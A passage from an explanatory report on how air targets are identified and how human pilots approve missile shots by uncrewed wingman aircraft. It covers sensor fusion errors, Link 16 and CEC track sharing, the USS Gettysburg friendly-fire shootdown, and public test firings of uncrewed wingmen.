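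After such a crossing, each aircraft has a 48 percent chance of being hostile. Farrell argues that software should give both tracks this mixed identity until new evidence separates them, and warns that a person who doesn't know about the crossing could make a catastrophic mistake. Under this approach, the pilot would see two suspect or unknown symbols where there had been one hostile and one friendly, which could be annoying in a fight but would accurately show what is known.

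New evidence about one of the aircraft also helps to identify the other. If one turns out to be a friend, the chance that the other is hostile rises from 48 to about 90 percent, even without a new sensor reading on it. Software that treats each track separately would not make this update. Schaub makes the general point in *Joint Identification of Multiple Tracked Targets* that the identities of several targets depend on one another, so the best estimate has to consider them together.

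Tracks can also break. If an aircraft flies behind a mountain for a minute at 300 meters per second, it can reappear anywhere within 18 kilometers of where it vanished. The software may join the new track to the old one and carry over the old identity, including any evidence about the takeoff point. Farrell recommends checking first whether the aircraft could have flown the distance and whether new identity evidence agrees with the old. If the software joined the tracks by mistake, the pilot would see what looked like a hostile aircraft that had disappeared briefly and come back.

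Sometimes the software makes two tracks from one aircraft. A radar 200 kilometers away with an error of one degree places the aircraft 3.5 kilometers from its true position, which may be far enough for the software to create a second track. The pilot then sees two symbols side by side and may send a missile at each. The error is more dangerous when a friendly aircraft has two tracks and the software attaches its IFF reply to only one. The other track then appears to be an aircraft that did not reply, and the software may multiply its estimated odds of being hostile by 20.

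The opposite error merges two aircraft into a single track, so the display shows only one. An enemy flying close to a friend may be hidden under the friend's symbol, or a missile fired at a hostile symbol may lock onto the friend instead.

### Fusion on the F-35

Some of these errors have occurred in the F-35, a modern fighter that combines data from its own radar, infrared cameras and receivers with tracks from other aircraft. *F-35 Mission Systems Design Development and Verification*, which gives the view of the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, describes the aim as returning the pilot "to the role of tactician", with software managing the sensors so that the pilot is free to decide what to do.

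Business Insider quotes the Pentagon's testing office as saying that fusion in an early software package, 2BS5, was "still deficient" for both the aircraft's own sensors and outside ones. The infrared cameras that look in all directions produced many false alarms and false tracks, even in later versions. In April 2016 the head of the testing office, Gilmore (2016), told the Senate that a later version, Block 3i, had inherited the fusion problems, but the program had released it anyway.

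Defense Update's *Missing Links in the Kill Chain* (2017) reports that testers in 2016 found tracks that split wrongly and single targets that appeared as several. POGO, a watchdog group that has long criticized the aircraft, likewise reports in *F-35 Continues to Stumble* that pilots were seeing double because the software failed to merge detections from different sensors.

Pilots learned to switch off some sensors to get rid of the extra tracks. Gilmore, as quoted by Defense Update, called this method "unacceptable for combat". Switching off a sensor removes the evidence it provides. In the worked example, a pilot who switched off the radar to remove a false track would also lose the match that raised the chance that the contact was hostile from 51 to 95 percent.

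By September 2018 Lockheed Martin and the military were happy with the fusion software after a difficult start, according to Aviation Today (2018). The software may well have improved, but this is the judgment of its seller and buyer. In its fiscal 2017 report, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the testing office DOT&E expected many known faults to remain when the main development phase ended. It also kept the details of problems with air-to-air weapons classified.

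The public record since then contains very little about fusion. DOT&E completed its main reports on F-35 combat testing in February 2024, and the government later released censored copies. In one, the findings on how well two newer software versions performed are blacked out. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* notes that the overall conclusions are hidden too.

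According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers the year to September 2025, DOT&E could not assess the combat effectiveness of 30R08, the latest software for older F-35s, because there had been too little testing. Testers filed 17 fault reports on it that year, six in the most serious category. Many of the faults affected functions that had worked in earlier versions.

The aircraft's mission systems can also become so unstable that the pilot has to reset them in flight. DOT&E warns that this could have severe consequences in combat and that pilots have tended not to report every reset. If a reset happened just before a shot, the pilot might lose the fused picture altogether.

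The situation was worse for F-35s with the newer TR-3 computers. The manufacturer had delivered 158 of them by the end of September 2025, but the American services had not received any that were ready for combat. TWZ's *It's Official F-35s Are Now Being Delivered Without Radars* reports that some new aircraft also lack a radar, one of the main sources of data for fusion.

DOT&E's latest report doesn't mention false or split tracks. Such tracks may have become rare since 2016, or DOT&E may discuss them only in classified reports. No public data show how often an F-35 pilot sees a wrong track or identity today.

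Even a good figure for the F-35 would not show how well fusion works with uncrewed wingmen. Mitchell and Schuck (2024), who work at Lockheed Martin, write in *An Open Architecture for Data Fusion* that engineers tune a fighter's fusion software to that aircraft's own sensors and to the kinds of track it needs to attack. A wingman adds sensors in new places with different errors, so whatever software combines the wingmen's reports, the F-22's or another, will need its own tuning and tests.

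### What the symbol leaves out

A fused symbol keeps the track's position, motion and label. The evidence behind the label usually stays in the computer that combined it or is lost.

A single identity label doesn't show the pilot, among other things, what evidence it is based on. A pilot who knew this could judge whether the F-22's own sensors add anything new. Bodenmüller points out that Link 16 transmits only the final result, so when the label comes from another aircraft over the link, even the F-22's computer may not have this information.

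The symbol can also hide the age of the evidence. The position may be two seconds old and the identity ten minutes old, but both look current because the symbol keeps moving. Old evidence can still be good, since an aircraft doesn't change its type or nationality in ten minutes, but it may have come from a different aircraft than the one now being tracked. The pilot therefore needs to know whether the track has crossed another or broken since the last identification. Farrell's method records these events, and a display could use that record to warn the pilot.

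Multiplying the odds can hide disagreement between sensors. A missing reply and a radar match raise the odds of "hostile" to 360 to 19. If a second sensor then supports "hostile" by a factor of 18 and a third supports "friend" by the same factor, the odds are again 360 to 19. The probability is 95 percent in both cases, but a pilot with thirty seconds to spare would have good reason to check the aircraft with the conflicting evidence. NATO's process alerts an operator to such conflicts, but the pilot may never hear of them if that operator is aboard the early-warning aircraft.

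The last thing missing is the software's confidence in the identity. A display could show a percentage, or the software could choose a less specific label when the evidence is weak, as Farrell's software can when it reports "fighter" instead of "F-16". Pilots can't read a list of evidence for each of forty tracks, but a display could show one for the track that a wingman is about to attack. If there is room for only one extra item, the source of the evidence may be more useful than the percentage, because a pilot who sees 99.7 percent can't tell whether the software counted the same radar report twice.

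## Receiving an identity over a data link

When the crew of the early-warning aircraft labels a distant aircraft hostile, Link 16 carries the track and the label to the F-22. The pilot then depends on both that crew's evidence and the network, which can deliver an old position, show two symbols for one aircraft, or fail to mark a friendly aircraft as friendly.

### What a Link 16 track contains

Every Link 16 radio keeps the same time and transmits in short slots that planners assign in advance. The messages have a fixed format. A message about another aircraft normally includes:

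- a track number, which every unit on the network uses for that aircraft
- its position, height, course and speed
- a track quality from 0 to 15
- an identity, such as unknown or hostile, and sometimes the type of aircraft

Track quality describes how accurately the sender knows the aircraft's position, not how sure anyone is about its identity, so a track of quality 15 can still have the wrong label.

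The age of the information is also easy to misjudge. The receiving computer can determine from the time slot when the sender transmitted, but a radar may have last detected the aircraft earlier. Between detections the sender can transmit a predicted position, so a one-second-old message may depend on a detection from 15 seconds earlier. The track quality should fall as the last detection gets older, but the identity normally stays the same until someone changes it.

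Friendly aircraft also report their own identity and position in a message called precise participant location and identification (PPLI). The position comes from the aircraft's navigation system. The network is encrypted, so a current PPLI is strong evidence of a friend, much like a valid IFF reply. But aircraft send PPLIs on a schedule, not in response to an interrogation, so an operator may not notice when they stop.

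### Who reports a track and who settles its identity

To avoid duplicate symbols, Link 16 procedures make one unit responsible for reporting each track, usually the unit with the highest track quality. The others keep following the aircraft on their own radars but don't transmit their tracks. If the reporting unit stops transmitting, or its track becomes clearly worse than another unit's, another unit takes over and keeps the same track number.

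The rule selects the unit with the best position data on an aircraft, which may not be the unit with the best evidence of its identity. Suppose the early-warning aircraft has an excellent track of another aircraft and labels it hostile because of a radar match with an enemy type. A destroyer has a poorer track of that second aircraft but has received a valid IFF reply from it. The early-warning aircraft keeps reporting the track, and everyone sees a hostile symbol unless the destroyer's crew objects.

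The destroyer's computer should detect that the two identities differ and alert an operator, who can accept the received label or dispute it by message. The two crews then compare their evidence, often by voice. If they can't agree, whoever holds identification authority for the area decides and can order every unit to change the label.

This takes time, and a missile fired from 70 kilometers away arrives in about a minute. The F-22 pilot may never hear of the dispute. If there is time for one question on the radio, "Does anyone hold this track as friendly?" is probably better than "Confirm hostile?" The crew that applied the hostile label can answer "Confirm hostile?" by repeating it, while the first question invites the destroyer to answer.

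### Sharing measurements instead of tracks

Units on Link 16 share finished tracks, while those on the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) share the measurements themselves. In *Detection Systems Information Fusion*, Bath, Boswell and colleagues (2005) explain how CEC works. They wrote for the Johns Hopkins laboratory that conceived CEC in the early 1970s, so they know the system well but are not neutral about it.

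Each ship or aircraft with CEC uses a separate high-capacity radio network to send out the distance, direction and elevation angle that its sensors measure. Every participant's computer matches each measurement to a track and updates the track, using the same software as the others. They all end up with the same picture, apart from small differences caused by delays and limited capacity.

Combining radar measurements helps most when the radars observe a target from different sides. Two radars that are each 100 kilometers from an aircraft might measure its distance to within 50 meters but its direction only to within half a degree. Either radar alone can misplace the aircraft sideways by about 870 meters. If their lines of sight are at right angles, each radar's distance measurement corrects the other's direction measurement, and the error falls to roughly 50 meters in both directions. A Link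 16 user who received the track from only one of these radars would still have the 870-meter error.

CEC can also preserve an aircraft's identity label for longer. When one radar loses the aircraft, another may still be tracking it, so the track continues and keeps its label. The shared track is accurate enough for a ship to fire at a target that only other ships or aircraft have detected. An uncrewed wingman can use another aircraft's track in a similar way, as the MQ-28 did in Australia.

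However, two ships that run the same software on the same measurements will agree even when both are wrong, so neither can check the other's identification. Bath and colleagues wrote that CEC's automatic identification was generally only one input to a final human decision.

### How shared tracks go wrong

At 300 meters per second, an aircraft covers 3 kilometers in 10 seconds, so a position reported 10 seconds ago is off by 3 kilometers unless the computer predicts the motion. Prediction removes most of the error if the aircraft flies straight. If the aircraft begins a hard turn with a radius of 3 kilometers just after the report, the predicted position is still off by about 1.5 kilometers. The computer may then match the next detection to the wrong aircraft and give it the label.

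Positions can also be wrong because the sender is misaligned. An error in a ship's estimate of its own position shifts all of its tracks by the same amount, while an error in the direction of its antenna shifts distant tracks more than near ones. If the ship's radar places every nearby friend 2 kilometers north of the position in that friend's PPLI, the ship is probably misaligned. But if the software treats the two positions as two aircraft, each friend will seem to have an unidentified aircraft near it.

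| Failure | Sign on the display | What else could cause the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | The symbol moves in a perfectly straight line, then jumps | The aircraft flew straight and then turned between reports |
| Misaligned positions | One sender's tracks all lie to the same side of friends' own reports | Other aircraft flying in formation with the friends |
| Duplicate tracks | Two symbols keep the same course, speed and spacing | Two aircraft flying in formation |
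| A friend's position report stops | The friendly symbol freezes or disappears, and an unknown one may appear nearby | The friend has crashed, and another aircraft is close by |
| One source seems to be several | Two reports appear, change and disappear together | Two sensors with an equally good view |

None of these signs is proof, so an operator usually has to ask another unit what it sees. The last failure is a form of double counting that networks make easy. A gateway, which connects two networks, may copy a track from one to the other, and a second gateway may send it back under a new track number. A crew could then receive its own report and mistake it for confirmation from someone else.

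A friendly aircraft's position reports can stop because its radio fails, it drops below the horizon or the pilot switches the radio off. In each case, other units lose that one aircraft's reports. If the receiving unit's own equipment fails instead, that unit may lose the labels for all friendly aircraft at once.

### The Gettysburg shootdown

Early on December 22, 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles over the Red Sea at two American F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected, and the other narrowly missed. A year later the Navy released a 152-page investigation with many passages blacked out.

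The Gettysburg led air defense for the carrier's strike group but had little recent practice with it, having spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. The Navy had also cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days because it was short of refueling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser took no part in planning that night's strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen that was attacking ships. People in its combat information center, where the crew follows tracks and controls weapons, did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return.

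#### The equipment

Link 16 had been unreliable aboard the Gettysburg for weeks. Air Force Times reports that it was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. GMT on the night of the shootdown. The shots came more than two hours later, so this outage can't fully explain them. But the investigators also listed a fault involving PPLI, the position reports that friendly units send over the link, so those reports might not have reached the crew's displays even after the link came back up.

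In statements quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the displays, said that the IFF equipment sometimes showed old replies, failed to show Mode 5 replies or failed to match replies with CEC tracks. Intermittent faults can be more dangerous than a complete failure, because the system appears to work each time it shows a friendly aircraft correctly.

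Several other things went wrong as the jets came back. The cruiser reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar on an E-2D early-warning aircraft overhead was having problems. A new shift took over in the combat information center, and according to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. Some watchstanders had been on duty for more than nine hours, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025).

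The crew had what the investigators called an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. When two jets appeared as unknown tracks, the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles like those the Houthis had fired earlier. Jets descending to land on a carrier fly low and toward the ships, so their flight path may have reinforced the mistake.

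#### The shots

The cruiser fired the first missile at about 11:25 p.m. GMT. The Super Hornet's crew watched it climb and assumed it was meant for a drone. Then it turned toward them, and they ejected just before it hit.

The cruiser fired at the second jet 92 seconds after the first, according to WHRO. Its crew switched on the afterburners and nearly ejected too, but the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea. AP reports instead that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact. The Gettysburg was also preparing to fire at a third fighter when someone aboard shouted "abort".

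While the cruiser was attacking a track as a missile, at least one display in the strike group showed it as friendly, and nobody resolved the conflict in time. At 11:25 the group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the color for friendly forces, on what others had called a cruise missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who monitored the battle for the group's admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

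#### A former captain's account

Kevin Eyer, who commanded three cruisers of the same kind, offered a more detailed explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, months before the Navy released its investigation. He wrote that PPLI messages, Mode 5 replies, and reports from the equipment that recognizes radar emissions sometimes got stuck in the cruiser's command software. According to Eyer, the Navy had delivered the software with these faults and had not told the crew about them.

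In his account, one operator received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landing. The ship then reduced its radar coverage, lost the jet, detected it again and labeled it a missile. Another operator recognized the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck. CEC was also down.

Eyer also passed on a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16. If so, the cruiser would not have received the jet's position report even if its own equipment had been repaired. He relied on people who each knew part of the story, so details such as the two operators' actions deserve less weight than the Navy's findings. The investigation does support his general point that the IFF and PPLI faults were real.

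The most worrying part of his account is the last safeguard. The cruiser automatically sends a Mode 5 challenge before it fires, and its missile system will not fire at an aircraft that replies correctly. But if the reply gets stuck in the ship's own software, or the equipment that receives it fails, the safeguard allows the shot, just as it would against an enemy.

#### The finding against the captain

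The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* and other outlets. They found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain a good one. They judged his decision against all the information available to him, including several signs that the jets were friendly.

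He could argue that software faults beyond his control had removed much of the evidence he needed. The investigators accepted that he could not control some of the causes, but found that he could have understood and reduced the problems with both the equipment and the crew's skills. That finding seems fair for faults that had recurred for weeks, but less fair for any that the Navy had not told him about.

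They also blamed others. People across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and the admiral should have stopped the second shot. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded American naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and training. The captain left the ship in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour and notes that the released report does not say whether the Navy fired him.

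The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" (people speaking up firmly when they see a mistake) and poor cohesion, but does not mention the equipment. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. That criticism fits what happened, but the operators could hardly have known how much to rely on their IFF if nobody had told them it was failing.

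#### Repairs since

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis air defense system. Officials said the problem between Aegis and IFF affected ships across the fleet, not just the Gettysburg. The general danger was known by 2012, when DOT&E issued a warning about Mode 5 and Aegis.

The Navy also began 15 training initiatives. One officer told reporters the service was "on a path to burn down that technical debt", which suggests some of the software faults remained a year after the shootdown.

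### No friendly signal, or no working receiver

An unknown track on the Gettysburg's displays could mean that the aircraft had not identified itself, or that it had but the ship could not display the identification. The two cases look alike but call for different conclusions. The table uses the earlier example of 95 friendly and 5 hostile aircraft, in which 95 percent of friendly aircraft reply when the equipment works, with the added assumption that no replies get through when it is down.

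| State of the ship's IFF | Chance that a friend shows no reply | Multiplier for the odds of hostile | Chance that an aircraft with no reply is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly working | 5% | 20 | 51% |
| 80% likely to be working | 24% | 4.2 | 18% |
| Certainly down | 100% | 1 | 5% |

If the IFF is down, the missing reply provides no evidence, and the chance that the aircraft is hostile stays at 5 percent. A crew that wrongly believes the equipment works will estimate that chance at ten times its real value. Even a one-in-five chance that the IFF has failed makes the missing reply much weaker evidence.

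A missing PPLI can make the mistake worse. Suppose a crew expects 95 percent of friends to answer IFF and 95 percent to appear on Link 16, and treats the missing IFF reply and the missing PPLI as independent evidence. It will multiply the odds that the aircraft is hostile by 20 twice, raising the probability from 5 percent to 95 percent. If a single fault in the ship's software has blocked both signals, the probability is still 5 percent.

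A crew can test its equipment on aircraft it already knows are friendly, such as its own helicopter or a tanker in its usual place. If each friend has an independent one-in-20 chance of failing to reply, three known friends will all fail to reply only once in 8,000 tests. If none of the three replies, the crew should therefore suspect its own equipment first. The test can still miss an intermittent fault, so crews need to repeat it and pass on the results when the shift changes.

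The F-22 pilot can't run this test on equipment aboard the early-warning aircraft, and the label that arrives over Link 16 doesn't normally show whether the sender's IFF was working. The sender's computer could add a warning when no known friend has replied recently, or the wingman's software could block the shot until one has. Blocking the shot would protect friends more reliably, but a force whose IFF failed during a real attack might then be unable to shoot back. A warning would leave the choice to the pilot, who could then ask the early-warning crew when they last saw a friendly reply from any aircraft.

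## Approving the wingman's shot

Once the F-22 receives a hostile label, the pilot has to decide whether a wingman should fire. Four types of uncrewed wingman have fired air-to-air missiles in publicly reported tests, and the reports show roughly how people and machines divided the work.

### The four test firings

| Aircraft and date | Target | Who detected and identified it | Whose track the shot used | Who approved |
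|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kizilelma (Turkey), November 30, 2025 | Jet-powered target drone | The Kizilelma detected it; who or what identified it is not public | The Kizilelma's own | Not public |
| MQ-28 (Australia), December 8, 2025 | Jet-powered target drone | The crew of an F/A-18F Super Hornet | The Super Hornet's, shared with the other aircraft | An operator aboard an E-7A early-warning aircraft |
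| YFQ-44A (United States), July 2026 | Digital target | Nobody, since the target existed only in software | One that Anduril's software received; its origin is not public | An operator; where that person sat is not public |
| YFQ-42A (United States), November 2026 | Digital target | Nobody, for the same reason | Not public | Not public, though Air Force policy requires a human operator |

In the Turkish test, the Kizilelma detected and tracked the target and used its own radar to guide the missile, a Turkish weapon roughly comparable to the AIM-120, according to The Strategist's *Not today, but soon* (2026). Trevithick reports that the drone launched two missiles, one of them at a physical target. The Strategist's best guess is that a crew member in one of the accompanying F-16s gave permission, because the Turkish air force would have wanted tight control over a first test. That is plausible,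 but neither the maker nor the air force has publicly confirmed it.

In the American tests, the missile's target existed only in software. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile fired in July "was tracking the target" but declined to give details. A missile's radar gets no echo from a simulated target, so this missile was presumably following positions that a computer supplied, or a simulated echo.

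Accounts also differ on whether the missile was inert. An Air Force spokesperson said it was, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). But D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*, notes that it carried the yellow and brown bands that mark an explosive warhead and rocket fuel. The difference doesn't matter for identification.

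D'Urso (2026) reports in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* that the YFQ-42A fired its missile from an internal weapons bay over the China Lake range in California. Before each American firing, testers flew the aircraft with inert missiles to check its handling and the data link between it and the weapon. The U.S. Air Force also checked in simulation that the YFQ-44A carried out an operator's commands precisely. These are the right things to check first, because a pilot's approval is useless if the drone does something other than what the pilot approved.

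### The Australian shot

The Australian test is the only one of the four with public information on both who identified the target and who approved the shot. Boeing, which built all three aircraft involved, describes the sequence of events in a press release that ASDNews reprinted as *Boeing, RAAF Achieve CCA Missile Fire from MQ-28 Ghost Bat*.

The MQ-28, the Super Hornet and the E-7A took off from separate places. Once the drone was airborne, an operator aboard the E-7A took "custodianship" of it, becoming responsible for safety and for overseeing the engagement. The Super Hornet, flying in formation with the drone, identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft received the targeting data. The MQ-28 then moved into position, the E-7A operator authorized the shot, and the drone fired an AIM-120 that destroyed the target.

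People gave the MQ-28A only four commands, according to FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input*. Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the head of the Australian air force, said the E-7A's custodian gave the drone the authority to "deploy, engage, and fire", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test*. Those may have been three of the four commands.

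The MQ-28's role in finding the target is less clear. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that neither Boeing nor the Australian military said whether the drone could have identified and tracked the target on its own. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* reports that photographs from the trial show no infrared sensor in the drone's nose, but do show the kind of nose cone that could cover a radar. Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot* (2025) says it is not public exactly how people controlled the drone, which data links they used or which sensors were following the target just before launch.

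The E-7A operator approved a shot at a target that another crew had identified. The F-22 pilot who receives a label over Link 16 is in the same position, but the Australian operator could probably check the identification more easily than many pilots could. An E-7A has a large radar, so the operator may have had a second track of the target to compare with the Super Hornet's. The operator could presumably also have asked the Super Hornet crew by radio what they had seen. Either step would have added a second human check to the Super Hornet crew's identification. Public accounts don't show whether the operator took either step or simply accepted the label.

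The operator also had only one drone to think about. Six months earlier, one operator aboard an E-7A had controlled two MQ-28s on a mission against an airborne target, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Key milestone in development of Australian made combat drone* (2025). With two drones and two targets, an operator would have half as long to consider each shot.

### Nobody had to work out whose aircraft it was

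No published account of the four firings suggests that anyone doubted the target's identity. The two American targets were digital. The Australian one was a Phoenix target drone. Pictures in The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025) show staff from the company QinetiQ preparing and launching it at the test range. The Turkish drone also fired at an aircraft provided as a target.

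This was sensible, because a range can't let an uncrewed aircraft fire its first missile while there is any chance that the target has people aboard. The Australian team also had little time, since it went from idea to shot in nine months, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025). But Chappell called the shot a "full combat replication test", which overstates how closely it replicated identification in combat.

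A test of identification would need to include some friendly aircraft among the tracks. Testers could give some of these aircraft a broken transponder, some a radar signature that resembles an enemy's, and some a wrong label copied from another aircraft. They would not tell the pilot which tracks were friendly, and they would count how many friendly aircraft the pilot approved for attack.

They would also need many runs. A pilot who got half of such cases wrong would still get four in a row right about once in 16 tries. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent, testers would need about 300 cases without a mistake. Digital targets make a missile test less realistic, but they suit this test well because software can generate hundreds of doubtful tracks without anyone firing a missile. The services may already run such tests in their simulators, but they have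 published no results for uncrewed wingmen.

### Approving one track or approving in advance

A pilot can approve an attack on one particular track or give the wingman advance permission to attack whatever meets certain conditions. The pilot knows much less about the target when giving advance permission, because the target may not have appeared yet.

In the Air Force's early plans, a person would approve particular tracks. Major General Scott Jobe, a planner at Air Combat Command, said in 2022 that a person would "target a particular track" and have the drone engage it, probably by marking it on a screen or pressing a button, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’*. The title comes from Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel, who imagined a pilot going through the possible targets and telling the drone which to spare and which to destroy.

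Jobe compared the drone to an extension of the fighter's weapons bay. The pilot decides whether to fire in either case, but may know less about the target when the missile comes from the drone. An F-22 pilot has often tracked a target with the jet's own radar before firing at it, whereas a wingman 40 kilometers ahead can fire at an aircraft that the F-22 has never detected.

Approving a particular track also leaves a gap between the approval and the launch. If the wingman needs 20 seconds to turn and reach a good firing position, the target moves 6 kilometers in that time, and its track may cross another one. If the software then swaps the two tracks, the pilot's approval now applies to an aircraft that the pilot had told the drone to spare. The obvious protection is to make the approval expire when the track breaks or crosses another, or after a fixed number of seconds, so that the wingman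 has to request approval again.

An advance permission might allow a wingman to fire at up to four hostile tracks inside a given block of airspace during the next ten minutes. Suppose one track is already there, three more appear later, and each has a 95 percent chance of being hostile. The chance that at least one of the four is a friend is then about 19 percent. The risk would be the same if the pilot approved the four tracks one at a time without checking any of them, but separate approvals give the pilot four chances to check. With the advance permission, the pilot has looked at one aircraft at most, and for the other three has approved the system's method of assigning labels.

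Some tests without live weapons already resemble advance permission. NAVAIR (2026), the US Navy's aviation command, reports a trial in which a virtual F/A-18 sent BQM-177A drones orders to defend set patrol areas, and the drones responded as ordered when simulated enemy aircraft moved toward those areas. Baykar, the maker of the Kizilelma, says its aircraft will eventually patrol designated airspace and intercept intruders on their own. The Strategist suggests this may mean zones in which anything in the air is an allowable target.

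A veto lies between these two forms: the wingman announces that it will fire at a certain track in, say, ten seconds unless the pilot stops it. Militaries call this having a human "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where nothing happens until the person agrees. If the pilot is too busy to respond, the shot goes ahead with a human on the loop but not with a human in the loop. Jobe used both terms in 2022, once in the same sentence ("in or on the loop"), so his remarks don't show which one the Air Force had in mind.

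### What the Air Force has promised

The Air Force's July 2026 announcement is firmer, because a rule that weapon release belongs "exclusively" to a human operator is hard to reconcile with giving that operator only a veto. But General White's phrase in the same announcement, "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters", leaves part of the decision to the drone.

The two statements agree if the parameters are narrow. The pilot picks the track and approves the shot, and perhaps sets a minimum distance from friendly aircraft and a time limit. The drone then flies to a firing position and releases the missile when those conditions hold, so it chooses the timing of a shot that a person has already approved. The July test fits this reading, because an operator tasked the aircraft to engage a target whose track the software already had.

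If the parameters are wide enough to include a block of airspace and a type of target, the statements are hard to reconcile. The pilot would still have decided that the drone may fire missiles, but the drone would decide which aircraft to fire at. One could call that a human decision to release a weapon, but the description would be odd and hard to square with the Air Force's promise that CCAs will not employ weapons autonomously. Outsiders can't rule out this arrangement without a published list of the parameters.

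Operators can already set limits on where such drones fly. In a demonstration described by Defense Advancement, an MQ-20 stayed inside zones an operator had marked as allowed and avoided those marked as forbidden. It also used an infrared sensor to measure the distance to a real aircraft. Limits on weapons would need more than marked zones, because the drone would also have to identify what is inside them.

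The Air Force also says the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times", which requires a working data link. If the link fails after the approval but before the launch, the wingman can either fire on an approval that nobody can withdraw, or hold its missile and perhaps let the enemy fire first. Holding fire is more consistent with the Air Force's statement, but the service has not said publicly which its drones would do, how long an approval lasts, or what makes it lapse.

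The person controlling the wingman may also change during a flight. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit working out how to use CCAs, said on a panel recorded in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026) that he expects "potentially dozens of different people" to interact with one aircraft in a day. An F-22 pilot could take over a wingman that already has a target assigned. The pilot would then need to know whether the last person had checked the target's identity or had only passed the target along.

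### What the pilot can check, and how long it takes

Before approving, the pilot can look for evidence that the label was not based on, but each check takes time. If the target and the wingman fly toward each other at 300 meters per second each, they close at 600 meters per second, and the distance between them shrinks by 18 kilometers during a 30-second check. The times in the table are assumptions for illustration, since no air force has published real ones.

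| Check | Time | Distance lost | What it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a fresh IFF question | 3 seconds | 1.8 km | A reply from a friend that was in standby or had a brief fault |
| Look up the sources behind the label | 5 seconds | 3 km | Whether several reports come from one sensor, and how old they are |
| Point the F-22's own sensors at the target | 10 seconds | 6 km | New evidence of the aircraft's type or emissions |
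| Ask a controller by radio | 30 seconds | 18 km | News that another unit holds the track as friendly |
| Wait until a wingman's infrared camera is within 32 km | 63 seconds | 38 km | A rough picture of the aircraft's shape |

An IFF interrogation is the obvious first check. The pilot spends nearly all of the three seconds selecting the target and reading the result. The interrogation can't identify the target if the equipment at either end has failed.

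Looking up the sources is nearly as quick, but only if the aircraft has the information. Link 16 transmits the label without the evidence behind it, so the pilot may have to ask by radio about a track from the early-warning aircraft. It is not known whether an operational CCA controller will display such a list. In tests so far, the pilot has controlled the drone from a tablet. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the program, told the same panel that the first pilots to try the software wanted "every bit of information" about the drone. As they came to trust it, they asked to see less and gave it general orders, which he compared to plays in a game. They were probably right to want less information about the drone's behavior. But a drone can fly perfectly toward a friendly aircraft, so a designer who simplifies the display should still keep the evidence about the target within reach.

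The F-22's own sensors can supply evidence that no one else has, but a second radar match can be wrong for the same reason as the first. Using the radar can give away the F-22's position, and the pilot has to turn first if the F-22 isn't pointing toward the target. What the F-22 can recognize at 70 kilometers is secret.

Asking a controller takes longer but can reach people with different information, such as which friendly aircraft are overdue. Suppose 5 of every 100 targets labeled hostile are really friends, and in 3 of those 5 cases somebody on the radio knows it. Asking every time then prevents 3 mistaken shots per 100 targets. Of the 97 targets left, 2 are still friends, so the risk of shooting a friend falls from 5 percent to about 2 percent.

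Waiting can help without any effort from the pilot, but it is also the check that benefits an enemy most. The target may turn away, answer a later IFF question or start its approach to a friendly airfield. The Tornado over Kuwait would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited a little longer.

#### How much time there is

These checks can overlap. In sequence, the first four take 48 seconds and use up almost 29 kilometers of range. If the software sends the IFF question and points the sensors while the pilot is on the radio, all four take about 30 seconds.

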